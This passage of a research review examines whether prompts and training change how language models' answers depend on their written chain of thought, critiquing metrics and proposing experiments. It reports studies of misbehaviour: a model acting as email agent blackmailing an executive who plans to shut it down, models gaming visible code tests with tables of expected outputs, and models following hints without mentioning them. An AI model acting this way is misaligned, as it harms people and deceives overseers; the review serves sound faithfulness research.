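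A fair test uses one method to find the circuits for two prompts, then compares their overlap with the overlap between circuits found by resampling under a single prompt. An overlap of 55% between prompts is little evidence of a change if two samples from the same prompt overlap by 60%, but good evidence if they overlap by 95%. By this standard, GPT-2's verb templates clearly use different circuits. Relabelling changes the grading circuits in most cases, while rewording alone has a small and inconsistent effect.

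Even a clear change of circuit can leave every arrow between prompt, reasoning and answer as it was.

### One word at a time

Almost all of these experiments end in a single short prediction, such as a verb, a name, a rating or a "yes". Yang and colleagues also had a model write code. When they strengthened the heads associated with Python by a suitable amount, a model that had been writing JavaScript switched to Python 90% of the time. But they measured only which language the model used, not whether the end of its output depended on what it wrote earlier. Feldhus and colleagues say their findings might extend to chain of thought, but they didn't test this.

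Written reasoning makes the comparison harder because the model makes hundreds of predictions, each with its own circuit, and each new word becomes part of the input for later predictions. Worked examples might, for instance, lead a model to set out a multiplication in columns instead of sentences. The circuit for the final answer may then change because the preceding text is different, even if the model relies on that text as much as before.

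To separate these effects, researchers would have to place the same reasoning text under both prompts and trace only the final answer. They could then compare the edges that carry information from the reasoning with those that carry it directly from the question. Researchers could tell these edges apart in circuits that record word positions, like those Feldhus and colleagues traced, but not from a single overlap figure for the whole circuit.

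## How much depends on the task and the training

Most of the prompt changes described so far only slightly changed the links between prompt, reasoning and answer. A different question or more training can change them much more, though some of the largest figures come from tests that may not have worked properly.

### Reviews with conflicting cues

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* ran its step-removal test on four sets of 100 invented items. One set had reviews with a single clear keyword, and another had reviews with two or three conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. A third set required a classification based on three separate features, and the last required three or four linked calculations. The table gives step necessity, the share of steps whose removal changed the answer.

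| Task | Claude Opus | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with one cue | 3% | 8% | 18% | 100% |
| Review with conflicting cues | 35% | 28% | 30% | 99% |
| Three features | 11% | 7% | 35% | 66% |
| Linked calculations | 7% | 18% | 43% | 98% |

Conflicting cues raised necessity by 32 points for Claude and 20 for DeepSeek. In the same study, the two requests added to DeepSeek's prompt raised necessity by 1.3 and 8.7 points. So the content of the input can have a large effect even when the wording of the instruction has a small one. Factors other than conflict also matter, since GPT-OSS had its highest score on calculations.

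The models may not have used their reasoning any differently on the conflicting reviews. Suppose a model adds up evidence and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Its input includes the review and two reasoning steps it has written, worth +2 and −1. If the review is clearly favourable and worth +4, the total is 5, and removing the first step leaves 3, so the answer stays positive. If the review is balanced and worth 0, the total is 1, and removing the same step leaves −1, so the answer changes to negative even though the step had the same weight in both cases. The same effect may explain the 8.7-point gain from the second request to DeepSeek.

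### Step necessity across models

The same test gave very different results for different models on ordinary movie reviews and school maths problems.

| Model | Reviews | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Grok-4, ordinary mode | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
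| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

The study attributes the high scores to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of having it copy sample answers. But DeepSeek made the R1 models in this comparison by distillation, training smaller models to reproduce the full R1's reasoning. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, so the study classes it as not trained by reinforcement learning because of how it behaves. Grok-4's low score is therefore not independent evidence that reinforcement learning explains the high scores.

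The remaining model, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, has scores on reviews that are hard to believe. When it saw the review and one of its own steps, its answer matched the original only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between the two possible labels would match about half the time. Either o4-mini reversed its verdict on nearly every review, or many of its replies contained no readable label and were counted as changed answers. The second explanation is more likely, since the researchers avoided using reviews with o4-mini in another test because of a content filter on Azure, the service that ran it.

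The same doubt applies to MiniMax's scores. MiniMax had 100% necessity on reviews with a single cue, and when the researchers asked it for a label without reasoning, in three different formats, it was right at most 1% of the time. A model that guessed would be right about half the time, so these results don't by themselves support the researchers' conclusion that it can't classify reviews without reasoning.

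An error in extracting answers can produce a high score on this test. The researchers first measured 73% necessity for Claude on news topics, but the figure fell to 3.5% after they corrected the program that extracted its answers.

### Supervised and preference tuning

Fu and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B on their tests of damaged reasoning and biased instructions. The first was the base model, which had learned only to continue text. The second had supervised tuning, which trains a model to reproduce sample answers. The third had direct preference optimisation, the method Somov and colleagues used to train models on edited checklists. All three received the same four worked examples.

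The effects below are the share of starting accuracy that the model lost, averaged across tasks. I have added the averages without Addition.

| Version | Damaged reasoning | Biased instruction | Biased instruction, without Addition | Causal chains (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.9% | 36.9% | 24.3% | 3 |
| Supervised tuning | 32.4% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 0 |
| Preference tuning | 30.1% | 19.7% | 23.7% | 1 |

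Fu and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning weakens the causal structure, and that preference tuning reduces the direct effect of the instruction but also the effect of the reasoning. The claim about the instruction depends almost entirely on Addition, where the effect was 100% for the base and supervised-tuned models and zero for the preference-tuned model. The base model's 100% comes from the single correct sum mentioned earlier. On the other five tasks, the three models differ by less than four percentage points.

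It is also uncertain whether reasoning has less effect after tuning. Much of the drop after supervised tuning comes from ProofWriter, where the effect fell from 32% to zero. On Multiplication, the preference-tuned model lost 60% of its correct answers when its reasoning was damaged, but this loss was not statistically significant, so the model can only have had a few correct answers to begin with.

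### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues tested a wider set of models and found causal chains in 30% of model-task pairs for ordinary models and 63% for reasoning models. Four of the five ordinary models date from 2023, so the comparison is partly between older and newer models. The three distilled reasoning models had causal chains on half their tasks, the same share as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the newest ordinary model. QwQ-32B, trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning, and the full DeepSeek-R1, which combines both methods, each had them on five of six tasks.

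The best comparison is between QwQ-32B and the instruction-tuned and distilled models compared earlier, because all three share a 32-billion-parameter base. Reinforcement learning does better in this comparison, but by only two labels. In the earlier experiments, changing the rule for drawing arrows changed the labels of seven of 24 pairs.

Fu and colleagues also trained two 3-billion-parameter models using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program rewards correct final answers. They tested each model at several points during training. The averages for the intermediate checkpoints are calculated from their results on six tasks.

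| Starting model | Training steps | Damaged reasoning | Biased instruction | Causal chains (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 0 |
| Base | 600 | 67.8% | 15.1% | 1 |
| Base | 1,000 | 62.8% | 11.1% | 0 |
| Base | 2,000 | 64.9% | 15.4% | 2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0 | 61.2% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Instruction-tuned | 200 | 53.0% | 7.7% | 2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1,000 | 63.1% | 12.8% | 3 |
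| Instruction-tuned | 2,000 | 58.7% | 5.5% | 4 |

After 600 training steps, the base model lost 27 points more of its starting accuracy than before when its reasoning was damaged, and 41 points less when it was given a biased instruction. On the same measure, worked examples raised the effect of GPT-3.5's reasoning by only 7 to 10 points. But the instruction-tuned model already had similar causal links before this training, so other kinds of tuning can apparently produce most of the same change. This is also evidence against a general rule, drawn from Mistral, that instruction tuning weakens causal structure.

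For the instruction-tuned model, the number of causal chains rose from one to four while the average effects barely changed. The base model had no causal chains at step 1,000, when the average effect of a biased instruction was at its lowest. The labels can therefore mislead readers about how much training changed a model.

Results still improved on some tasks. In the instruction-tuned model, the effect of a biased instruction fell from 13.1% to zero on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 11.2% to 1.5% on ProofWriter. The training problems were all mathematical, so the ProofWriter result suggests that resistance to wrong suggestions carried over to logic. On Addition, however, the effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

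Fu and colleagues also added irrelevant facts to the MATH500 problems, such as values for variables that the question didn't use. With these facts added, the instruction-tuned model lost 39% of its accuracy before training, but only about 17% after. Irrelevant facts can cause errors in the written reasoning as well as in the final answer, so this result doesn't show which link changed.

### Why RFEval finds a loss

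Han, Lee and Do (2026) found in *RFEval* that reinforcement learning made reasoning less faithful. They placed a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and used another model to identify which answer each part of the output supported. They compared different versions of two open models by the percentage of outputs that counted as faithful.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
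|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised tuning | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | Not tested |
| Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites this work as showing that reinforcement learning reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. That is right for reinforcement learning after supervised tuning, but MiMo's score fell by only 0.6 points when it went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

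The RFEval score also depends on whether the model's outputs are consistent, so it measures something quite different from the effect of damaged reasoning. An output counts as faithful only if the model's outputs before and after the flawed argument are both consistent, and either its reasoning or its answer has changed. A model can depart from the flawed argument and remain consistent only if it identifies what was wrong.

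Suppose a model originally answers A, and the inserted argument supports B. The published formula gives these results.

| What the model does next | Consistent | Reasoning or answer changed | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to B and answers B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the mistake, then reasons to A and answers A | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons to A without mentioning the mistake and answers A | No | No | No |
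| Reasons to B and answers A | No | Yes | No |

A model that gets better at rejecting bad arguments can therefore lose points, even if it explains exactly what is wrong with them. Only the last row clearly suggests that the answer bypassed the reasoning. In the two rows above it, the answer may follow entirely from the model's new reasoning.

Han and colleagues report that most failures were inconsistencies after the flawed argument. In GPT-OSS and Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral, the inconsistency was often between the inserted argument and the model's own continuation. In the Qwen and distilled R1 models, it was more often between the new reasoning and the explanation or answer, which is stronger evidence of a direct path. Faithfulness was lowest in code (24%) and maths (28%). Han and colleagues think this is because models must correct an error to finish these problems, and often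 do so without mentioning it.

They suggest that reinforcement learning lowers the score because the reward depends on the final answer and the format, not on whether the reasoning is coherent. Both this and Fu and colleagues' finding could be true, since training could make a model less responsive to wrong suggestions in the prompt and more likely to correct its reasoning without saying so.

Step necessity and RFEval scores can differ widely for the same model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 91% step necessity on school maths problems but scored only 33% on RFEval's maths task, which takes about 70% of its problems from the same collection. The two results were closer for GPT-OSS-120B, at 11% and 16%. The step-removal study counts GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, but OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, so its low step necessity is evidence that reinforcement learning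 is not enough to make steps matter.

Reasoning training doesn't guarantee a close link between reasoning and answers on other tests either. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* reports that six reasoning models followed some inserted reasoning steps but not others, and that their answers often didn't match the conclusions they had reasoned to.

### Training the path itself

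Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) kept that reward but changed how the model learned from it. In the most consistent of their four methods, only positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to weight updates. Of the other three, one blocks attention from the answer to the prompt during learning, one blocks only the learning signal along that route, and one disturbs the prompt's internal representation.

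They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that each came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the guess but rarely mentioned it. All four methods made the model mention the guess more often, and the reasoning-only method also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong.

To check that the mentions mattered, they changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. If $E_P$ is the shift from changing the prompt and $E_C$ the shift from changing the reasoning, their index is

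$$\frac{E_C - E_P}{E_C + E_P}$$

Shifts of 3 for the reasoning and 1 for the prompt would give an index of 0.5. The index grew more negative under ordinary training, so the answer came to depend more on the guess in the prompt. It stayed near or above zero under three of the four methods. This is direct evidence that training can change the path a hint takes to the answer.

The methods often revealed a shortcut in the model's reasoning without stopping the model from using it. Jia and colleagues rewarded models when their repaired code passed a set of visible tests, and the models learned to write tables of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. They still did this under the four new methods, but three of the methods made them much more likely to include the table in their reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on maths without hints and later given wrong ones. It followed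 them about as often under the reasoning-only method as under ordinary training, though it continued to mention them.

CASE, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains a model to take its answer from the reasoning. Some training examples pair a question with different reasoning and the answer that reasoning supports. Others keep the reasoning and answer fixed but add a wrong hint or remove the question. When the model writes its answer, a mask also stops it from attending directly to most of the question.

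Across three models and four datasets, CASE raised a combined faithfulness score by an average of 37% over the best competing method in each case, with almost the same average accuracy. But for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of science questions, most of the gain came from the mask.

| Version | Combined score, easy set | Answers changed by swapping the question | Combined score, hard set | Answers changed by swapping the question |
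|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.165 | 35.8% | 0.297 | 32.4% |
| Training only | 0.217 | 23.0% | 0.320 | 18.8% |
| Mask only | 0.627 | 1.8% | 0.630 | 2.8% |
| Both | 0.646 | 0.2% | 0.650 | 0.8% |

Training alone did weaken the direct link from question to answer, reducing the changes caused by swapping the question by more than a third. The mask nearly eliminated those changes because the model could no longer see the question directly. The mask also makes the combined score easier to raise, because one of the score's four tests replaces the reasoning with dots. With the mask on, this leaves the model with little except the answer options, so its answer will often change, however much it normally relies on its reasoning.

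Like the separate contexts described earlier, the mask changes the system around the model without changing its weights. The question can still affect the answer indirectly. The model has access to the question while writing its reasoning, so the internal values stored for the reasoning text can contain information about the question that the words don't.

### Answers without written steps

The step-removal test in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* prompted models to think step by step, but GPT-OSS-120B often answered medical questions with just a single letter, while Claude Opus nearly always wrote several steps. A model's score on the test covers only the questions on which it wrote at least two steps.

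GPT-3.5 could add long numbers without writing out the steps, and when it did write them, its answers depended far more on the prompt than on those steps. The same may be true of newer models on much harder problems. An instruction that makes one model rely on its written reasoning may therefore have less effect on a successor that can work out the answer before it writes anything.

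## Experiments that would separate a structural change from a gain in accuracy

A new prompt can change the reasoning a model writes and how much the answer depends on that reasoning. Most of the prompt comparisons described so far, including the tests of GPT-3.5 with worked examples, let both change at once.

### Swapping reasoning between prompts

Researchers could separate a structural change from a gain in accuracy by having the model answer from reasoning it wrote under a different prompt. Suppose prompt A is a plain arithmetic question and prompt B adds an instruction to rely on the working. The model writes working for the same 100 sums under each prompt. The researchers then pair each set of working with each prompt, which gives four combinations, and have the model produce only the final total.

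The experimenters run each combination twice, first with the model's working as written and then with an edit that leads to a known, different answer. For 347 + 285, the edit might lead to 642 instead of 632. The model's answer counts as following the edit only if it changes from 632 to 642. If it changes to 618, the edit may just have disrupted the calculation.

The figures below are invented. They show how many of the 100 answers follow the edit in two imagined outcomes.

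| Working written under | Answer given under | If B changes how the model uses its working | If B changes only the working it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 30 | 30 |
| A | B | 55 | 32 |
| B | A | 32 | 55 |
| B | B | 57 | 57 |

An ordinary comparison includes only the top and bottom rows, so it finds a rise from 30 to 57 in both cases. The middle rows distinguish them. If $F_{AB}$ is the share of answers that follow the edit when the model wrote the working under A and answers under B, then

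$$\text{Change in use} = \frac{(F_{AB} - F_{AA}) + (F_{BB} - F_{BA})}{2}$$

This is 25 points in the first imagined outcome and 2 in the other.

When the model answers from the same working under both prompts, the researchers can make word-for-word identical edits. Working that the model writes itself will differ between A and B, so the researchers can only make the same kind of edit at a comparable step. The design therefore measures a change in how the model uses its working more cleanly than a change in what it writes.

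The underlying theory comes from experiments on people. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, describe a crossover design, in which researchers observe how a treatment changes some intermediate variable, then switch the treatment while holding that variable at its observed value. They also define a causal interaction, which exists when

$$Y(1, m) - Y(1, m') \neq Y(0, m) - Y(0, m')$$

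Here 1 and 0 can represent prompts B and A, and m and m′ the original and edited working. The inequality then means that the edit affects the answer differently under the two prompts. Imai and colleagues warn that such an interaction doesn't show that the treatment's effect passes through the intermediate variable. Prompt B might make the model rely more on its working without changing the working. B would then have no mediated effect, even though it had strengthened the link between the working and the answer.

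In a crossover experiment, a person may remember the first half during the second, but nothing carries over for a model with fixed weights if each run starts from a fresh context. The design also assumes that the manipulation affects the outcome only through the intermediate variable. Replacing the model's reasoning with other reasoning could break that assumption if the model processes the replacement differently from its own.

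Some studies have run parts of this design. Zaman and Srivastava swapped reasoning between prompts with and without a hint, but didn't also edit the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* added a request to the prompt but removed it before testing the steps, so it measured only the request's effect on what DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more drastic swap in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map on which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In 396 pairs of decisions that had led to different moves, they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from the other. The model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the prompt 0.13 to 0.17, so in this task the reasoning influenced the model's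 choice much more than the map did. The prompts described different situations but gave the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an instruction could change how much the model relies on each.

To support a claim that prompt B produced a causal chain, researchers would also have to test whether hints and the question affect the answer directly. They could hold the working fixed while adding the same wrong hint to both prompts and, in a separate test, while swapping the question.

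### How many questions the comparison needs

In the invented example, the same edits to working written under A changed 30 of 100 answers under A and 55 of 100 under B. The difference is 25 points. If different questions had gone to each prompt, its standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.068$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 13 points either way, so the data are compatible with a difference of 12 to 38 points.

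Using the same questions under both prompts usually narrows the interval. If the answer follows the edit under both prompts for 28 questions, only under prompt A for 2, and only under prompt B for 27, the totals are still 30 and 55. But the interval shrinks to about 9 points either way, because most of the variation between questions cancels out.

Smaller differences need far more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% at the usual 5% cutoff, with separate questions for each prompt, researchers need

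$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.60)}{(0.40 - 0.30)^2} \approx 353$$

questions per prompt. With 100 per prompt, they would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting 30% against 35% takes about 1,372 per prompt. These numbers refer to questions, not edits, because several edits to the same solution tend to succeed or fail together.

Researchers also have to test the difference between the prompts directly, because separate significance tests under each prompt can't replace this. Suppose damaging the reasoning lowers accuracy by 6.4 points under prompt A and 14 points under prompt B, each with a standard error of 5 points. The p-values (the chance of an effect at least this large if there were really none) are about 0.2 and 0.005. With a 1% cutoff, researchers would draw an arrow from reasoning to answer under B but not under A, and the new prompt would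 seem to have created the link.

But the difference is only 7.6 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2}$, or about 7.1. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 21, which includes zero. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) uses the same pair of p-values to show that a result that looks very strong and one that most researchers would dismiss can differ by no more than noise. Counting how many tasks change from one causal pattern to another under a new prompt repeats, for each task, the mistake of treating such a difference as real.

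### When better accuracy looks like a new structure

Many tests edit only reasoning that led to a correct answer. In such a test, a gain in accuracy alone can raise the share of answers that the edits change. In another invented example, edits change 10% of the answers to easy questions and 60% of the answers to hard ones, under either prompt.

| | Easy questions answered correctly | Hard questions answered correctly | Answers changed by edits |
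|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 80 | 20 | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Prompt B | 80 | 80 | 56 of 160 (35%) |

Prompt B seems to make the answers depend more on the reasoning, but it has only brought more hard questions into the test.

Differences in difficulty between existing tasks are large enough to cause this problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* planted errors in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and let the model continue. The errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of that rise could come from the type of edit, because only the maths problems had numerical edits. But the rate also ranged from 7.5% to 53.7% across MMLU subjects that shared a format and a set of edits.

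An experiment can separate a structural change from a gain in accuracy by using the same questions under both prompts and grouping them by difficulty, as measured in separate runs. Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly under both prompts also ensures that the prompts are compared on the same questions, but it excludes those the model answers correctly only under the new prompt.

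Even on a single question, a prompt can make the model less sure of its answer, and a less certain answer is easier to change. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the added sentence always switched its choice. When the probability was 0.95 or above, the sentence switched the choice 62.5% of the time.

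Researchers can allow for differences in the model's initial confidence by recording how far an edit to the reasoning shifts the log-odds of the answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as well as whether the answer changes. An edit that lowers an answer's probability from 95% to 70% shifts its log-odds by about 2.1. An edit that lowers it from 70% to 22% shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but only the second edit makes the original answer unlikely. If prompt B lowers the probability before the edit from 95% to 70%, more answers will change even though the reasoning has the same weight as before.

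### Different wordings and different edits

An effect found with one instruction may depend on its exact wording. *PILAPS* (2026) tested eight models in English and Chinese on how well they infer what a speaker means, using three wordings of each type of prompt. Accuracy varied more across wordings for prompts that asked for reasoning than for plain prompts. The study didn't measure whether answers depended on the reasoning, but that dependence could easily vary with wording too.

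Suppose five wordings of "rely on your working" raise the share of answers that follow an edit by 25, 10, 6, 2 and −3 points. The average is 8 points, but with only five wordings its 95% interval extends about 13 points either way. Testing each wording on thousands more questions would measure those five effects very precisely, but we would still know little about the effect of a new wording. The same applies to worked examples, so a claim about few-shot prompting needs many sets of examples.

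The type of edit can also make a large difference on one task even when it makes little difference overall. On a multistep arithmetic task in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, while errors expressed in words did so in at most 24.2%. Overall, the paper attributes only 0.8% of the variation that its statistical model explains to the type of edit, and 98.8% to the difficulty of the task.

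Comparing different edits to a model's reasoning fairly requires matching how much text they alter. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which studies reasoning in several languages, found that paraphrases changed 16% of answers and planted mistakes only 8%, even though a paraphrase should keep the meaning. But the paraphrases altered much more of the text, with a median similarity to the original of 0.68 to 0.82, compared with at least 0.99 for the planted mistakes.

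Each combination of prompt and reasoning also needs a neutral edit, which changes the text but not the answer it supports. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change their behaviour. It also compared partial reasoning with neutral filler and found that the base model depended only modestly on the content of its reasoning. Suppose a misleading edit changes 30% of answers under prompt A and 55% under prompt B, while a neutral edit changes 5% under A and 25% under B. The content then accounts for at most about 30 points under B, and most of the rise from 30% to 55% reflects greater sensitivity to any edit.

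A prompt may also help a model handle one kind of edit without changing how it uses reasoning in general. One of the instructions that Somov and colleagues tested warned the model that someone might have altered its checklist. A model given this warning could accept altered marks but still ignore a missing or reordered step. To check for this, researchers should develop the instruction with some kinds of edit and test it on others.

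### Edits that look foreign

If the model detects that it didn't write an edit, it may ignore the edit or change its behaviour for that reason. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open reasoning models could detect such edits. They altered half of the reasoning texts and warned the models in the prompt that the text might have been changed. The models' detection accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and without the warning it was no better than guessing.

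The models detected some edits more easily than others. When Napa and colleagues told the models that a text contained one inserted, irrelevant step, the models located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on a set of exam questions. They located a single deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. So edits for a prompt comparison should be relevant to the problem. Closed frontier models may be better at detecting edits, but Napa and colleagues couldn't test them because their providers don't let users write the start of the model's reasoning.

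In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use resampling to replace a sentence in a model's reasoning with one the model could have written at that point, which avoids inserting foreign text. They cut the reasoning at some sentence and have the model write the next sentence many times. They then choose one with the meaning they want, such as doubt about a plan, and let the model continue from there.

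One experiment compared resampled sentences with ordinary edits in a fictional scenario where a model, working as a company's email agent, could blackmail the executive planning to shut it down. Sentences written by a person, or taken from another model or context, had effects clustered near zero. Resampled sentences reduced blackmail by up to 100% for some of the meanings tested. Yet handwritten sentences shifted the plan in the nearby text almost as often as resampled ones (64.7% versus 67.4% of the time). Models often seem to have reacted to a handwritten sentence and then returned to their earlier plan.

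This is a problem for the swapped design, because reasoning that is likely under prompt A may be unlikely under prompt B. Researchers can calculate each text's probability under both prompts and use texts that are plausible under both. They should also check how often the unedited text leads to its original answer after the swap. If that happens much less often under one prompt, the model is probably handling the swapped text differently.

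Resampling also helps with tests that remove a step, since the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer reappears, and they define the idea's resilience as the number of attempts this takes. Without repeated resampling, a prompt that makes the model restate its steps more often would make each step look less necessary.

### Resampling to follow a hint

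Macar and colleagues used the same approach to find out where a hint affects reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model pick that option at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they took one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

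They then put the first sentence of that text after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. If 20 of 100 continuations give the hinted answer after five sentences and 26 do after six, the sixth sentence raised the share giving the hinted answer by 6 percentage points.

The share usually rose gradually across the text instead of jumping at one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices about what to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint. The reasoning still had an influence after they removed the hint, so it carried part of the hint's effect.

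The size of that part is harder to establish because the texts were selected for ending in the hinted answer, and such a text will tend to lead there whether or not a hint produced it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used the method on medical questions with the same model. The wrong answer reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through the median text after a false clinical claim, and 72% of the way through after a bare assertion that an option was correct. They acknowledge that they had no matching texts written without a cue, so some of the late rise may be how a model ordinarily settles on an answer.

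Researchers could compare two prompts by following each with the same partial reasoning and plotting how the model's answers change as they add sentences. They would have to ask for the answer immediately after each addition, because if the model kept reasoning, the prompt would also influence the new text.

### Patching the steps a model states

Editing the text shows whether the answer depends on the visible words. Activation patching leaves those words unchanged and can test whether the answer depends on what the network computes at the tokens of a written step.

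*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests whether a model's stated steps carry information to its answer. It uses two small open models and problems that require looking up a chain of two to six facts about made-up names. In a simplified version, Dax's teacher is Wug, Wug's neighbour is Lorp and Fep's neighbour is Toma. Asked for the neighbour of Dax's teacher, the model writes "Wug" as a step and answers "Lorp". The researchers run the problem again with Fep as the teacher, so the model writes "Fep". They copy the internal values at "Fep" into the original run at the position of "Wug" and let the model continue. If it now answers "Toma", the stated step carried information to the answer.

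For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of 851 such patches at layer 8 produced the predicted answer. Patching random positions produced it about 11% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never did. Editing the written step on the same problems produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. On matched items, only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases and only the patch did in 14, a difference of 11.4 points. The published margin of 2.8 points for patching seems to treat the 851 patches as independent, but they came from only 224 problems, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

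The gap between the two tests was 20.2 points on problems with two facts and 6.6 points on those with six. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8% on patching overall, and its score fell from 68.4% with two facts to 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps.

Some of the gap probably comes from the patch itself. A patch at layer 8 leaves "Wug" represented in the earlier layers, which can still affect later text, whereas editing the text changes every layer. Patching the original fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted only 83% of the time, five points below the 88% for text editing. Patching may therefore be unable to reach 88%, however much the model relies on its steps.

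Failed patches are generally weak evidence. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided a model was from its internal values at one position. Yet adding a direction associated with a particular move changed the model's choice to that move only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random direction, although adding a single sentence usually changed the choice. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) points out that a successful patch shows that changing some internal value is enough to shift the output, but not that the model relies only on that value.

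Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used one form of prompt throughout. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead patches between two prompts, copying internal values from a run that asks for step-by-step reasoning into one that asks only for the answer. When patching corrects an answer, it shows that the copied values contained useful information, but not that either prompt makes the model use its written steps more than the other does.

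A direct test would use the same reasoning with both prompts, patch the same step in each, and compare how often the predicted answer appears. Researchers would need to try every layer, since a new prompt might change only the layer where the network uses the step. Choosing the positions to patch in advance would also avoid comparing two newly found circuits, which can differ by chance.

### Setting the verdict in advance

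*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) sets three conditions for an experiment that can decide between explanations of reasoning. Researchers must change one factor at a time, pair each change with a matched control, and state beforehand which result would support which explanation. Wang also asks for a condition that adds computation without changing the content of the reasoning, because a prompt that lengthens the reasoning gives the model more steps in which to compute. In the swapped design, the model answers from identical text under both prompts, so extra reasoning can't explain a difference in its answers. Prompt B may still be longer than prompt A, which researchers can correct by adding neutral text to A.

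The advance plan should state the smallest change that would matter. If that is 5 percentage points, the experiment can rule out a change that matters only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a nonsignificant result isn't enough. If the true rate is 30% under both prompts, an interval of 5 points either way takes about 645 separate questions per prompt. Using the same questions under both prompts would usually take fewer.

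The table assumes that the experiment has enough questions and uses the controls above.

| Result under the new prompt | Claim it supports | Claim it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, but the effects of edits and wrong hints stay within the chosen margin | The prompt improved accuracy without changing the links | The gain came from a new causal structure |
| The same edited reasoning changes more answers, and neutral edits don't | The prompt made the answer depend more on the reasoning | The prompt changed only what the model wrote |
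| Edits have more effect only on reasoning written under the new prompt, whichever prompt is present for the answer | The prompt changed the content or form of the reasoning | The prompt changed how the model uses reasoning |
| Misleading and neutral edits both change more answers, by similar amounts | The answers became easier to disturb | The content of the reasoning gained influence |
| More answers change, but edits shift the log-odds by the same amount | The model became less sure of its answers | The reasoning gained weight |
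| Edits have more effect, while wrong hints and swapped questions have less when the reasoning is fixed | The model moved toward a causal chain | The prompt strengthened every influence on the answer |
| Edits and wrong hints both have more effect | Full connection became stronger | The model moved toward a causal chain |
| The effect appears with only one wording or one kind of edit | That wording has a narrow effect | Prompts of this type generally change the structure |
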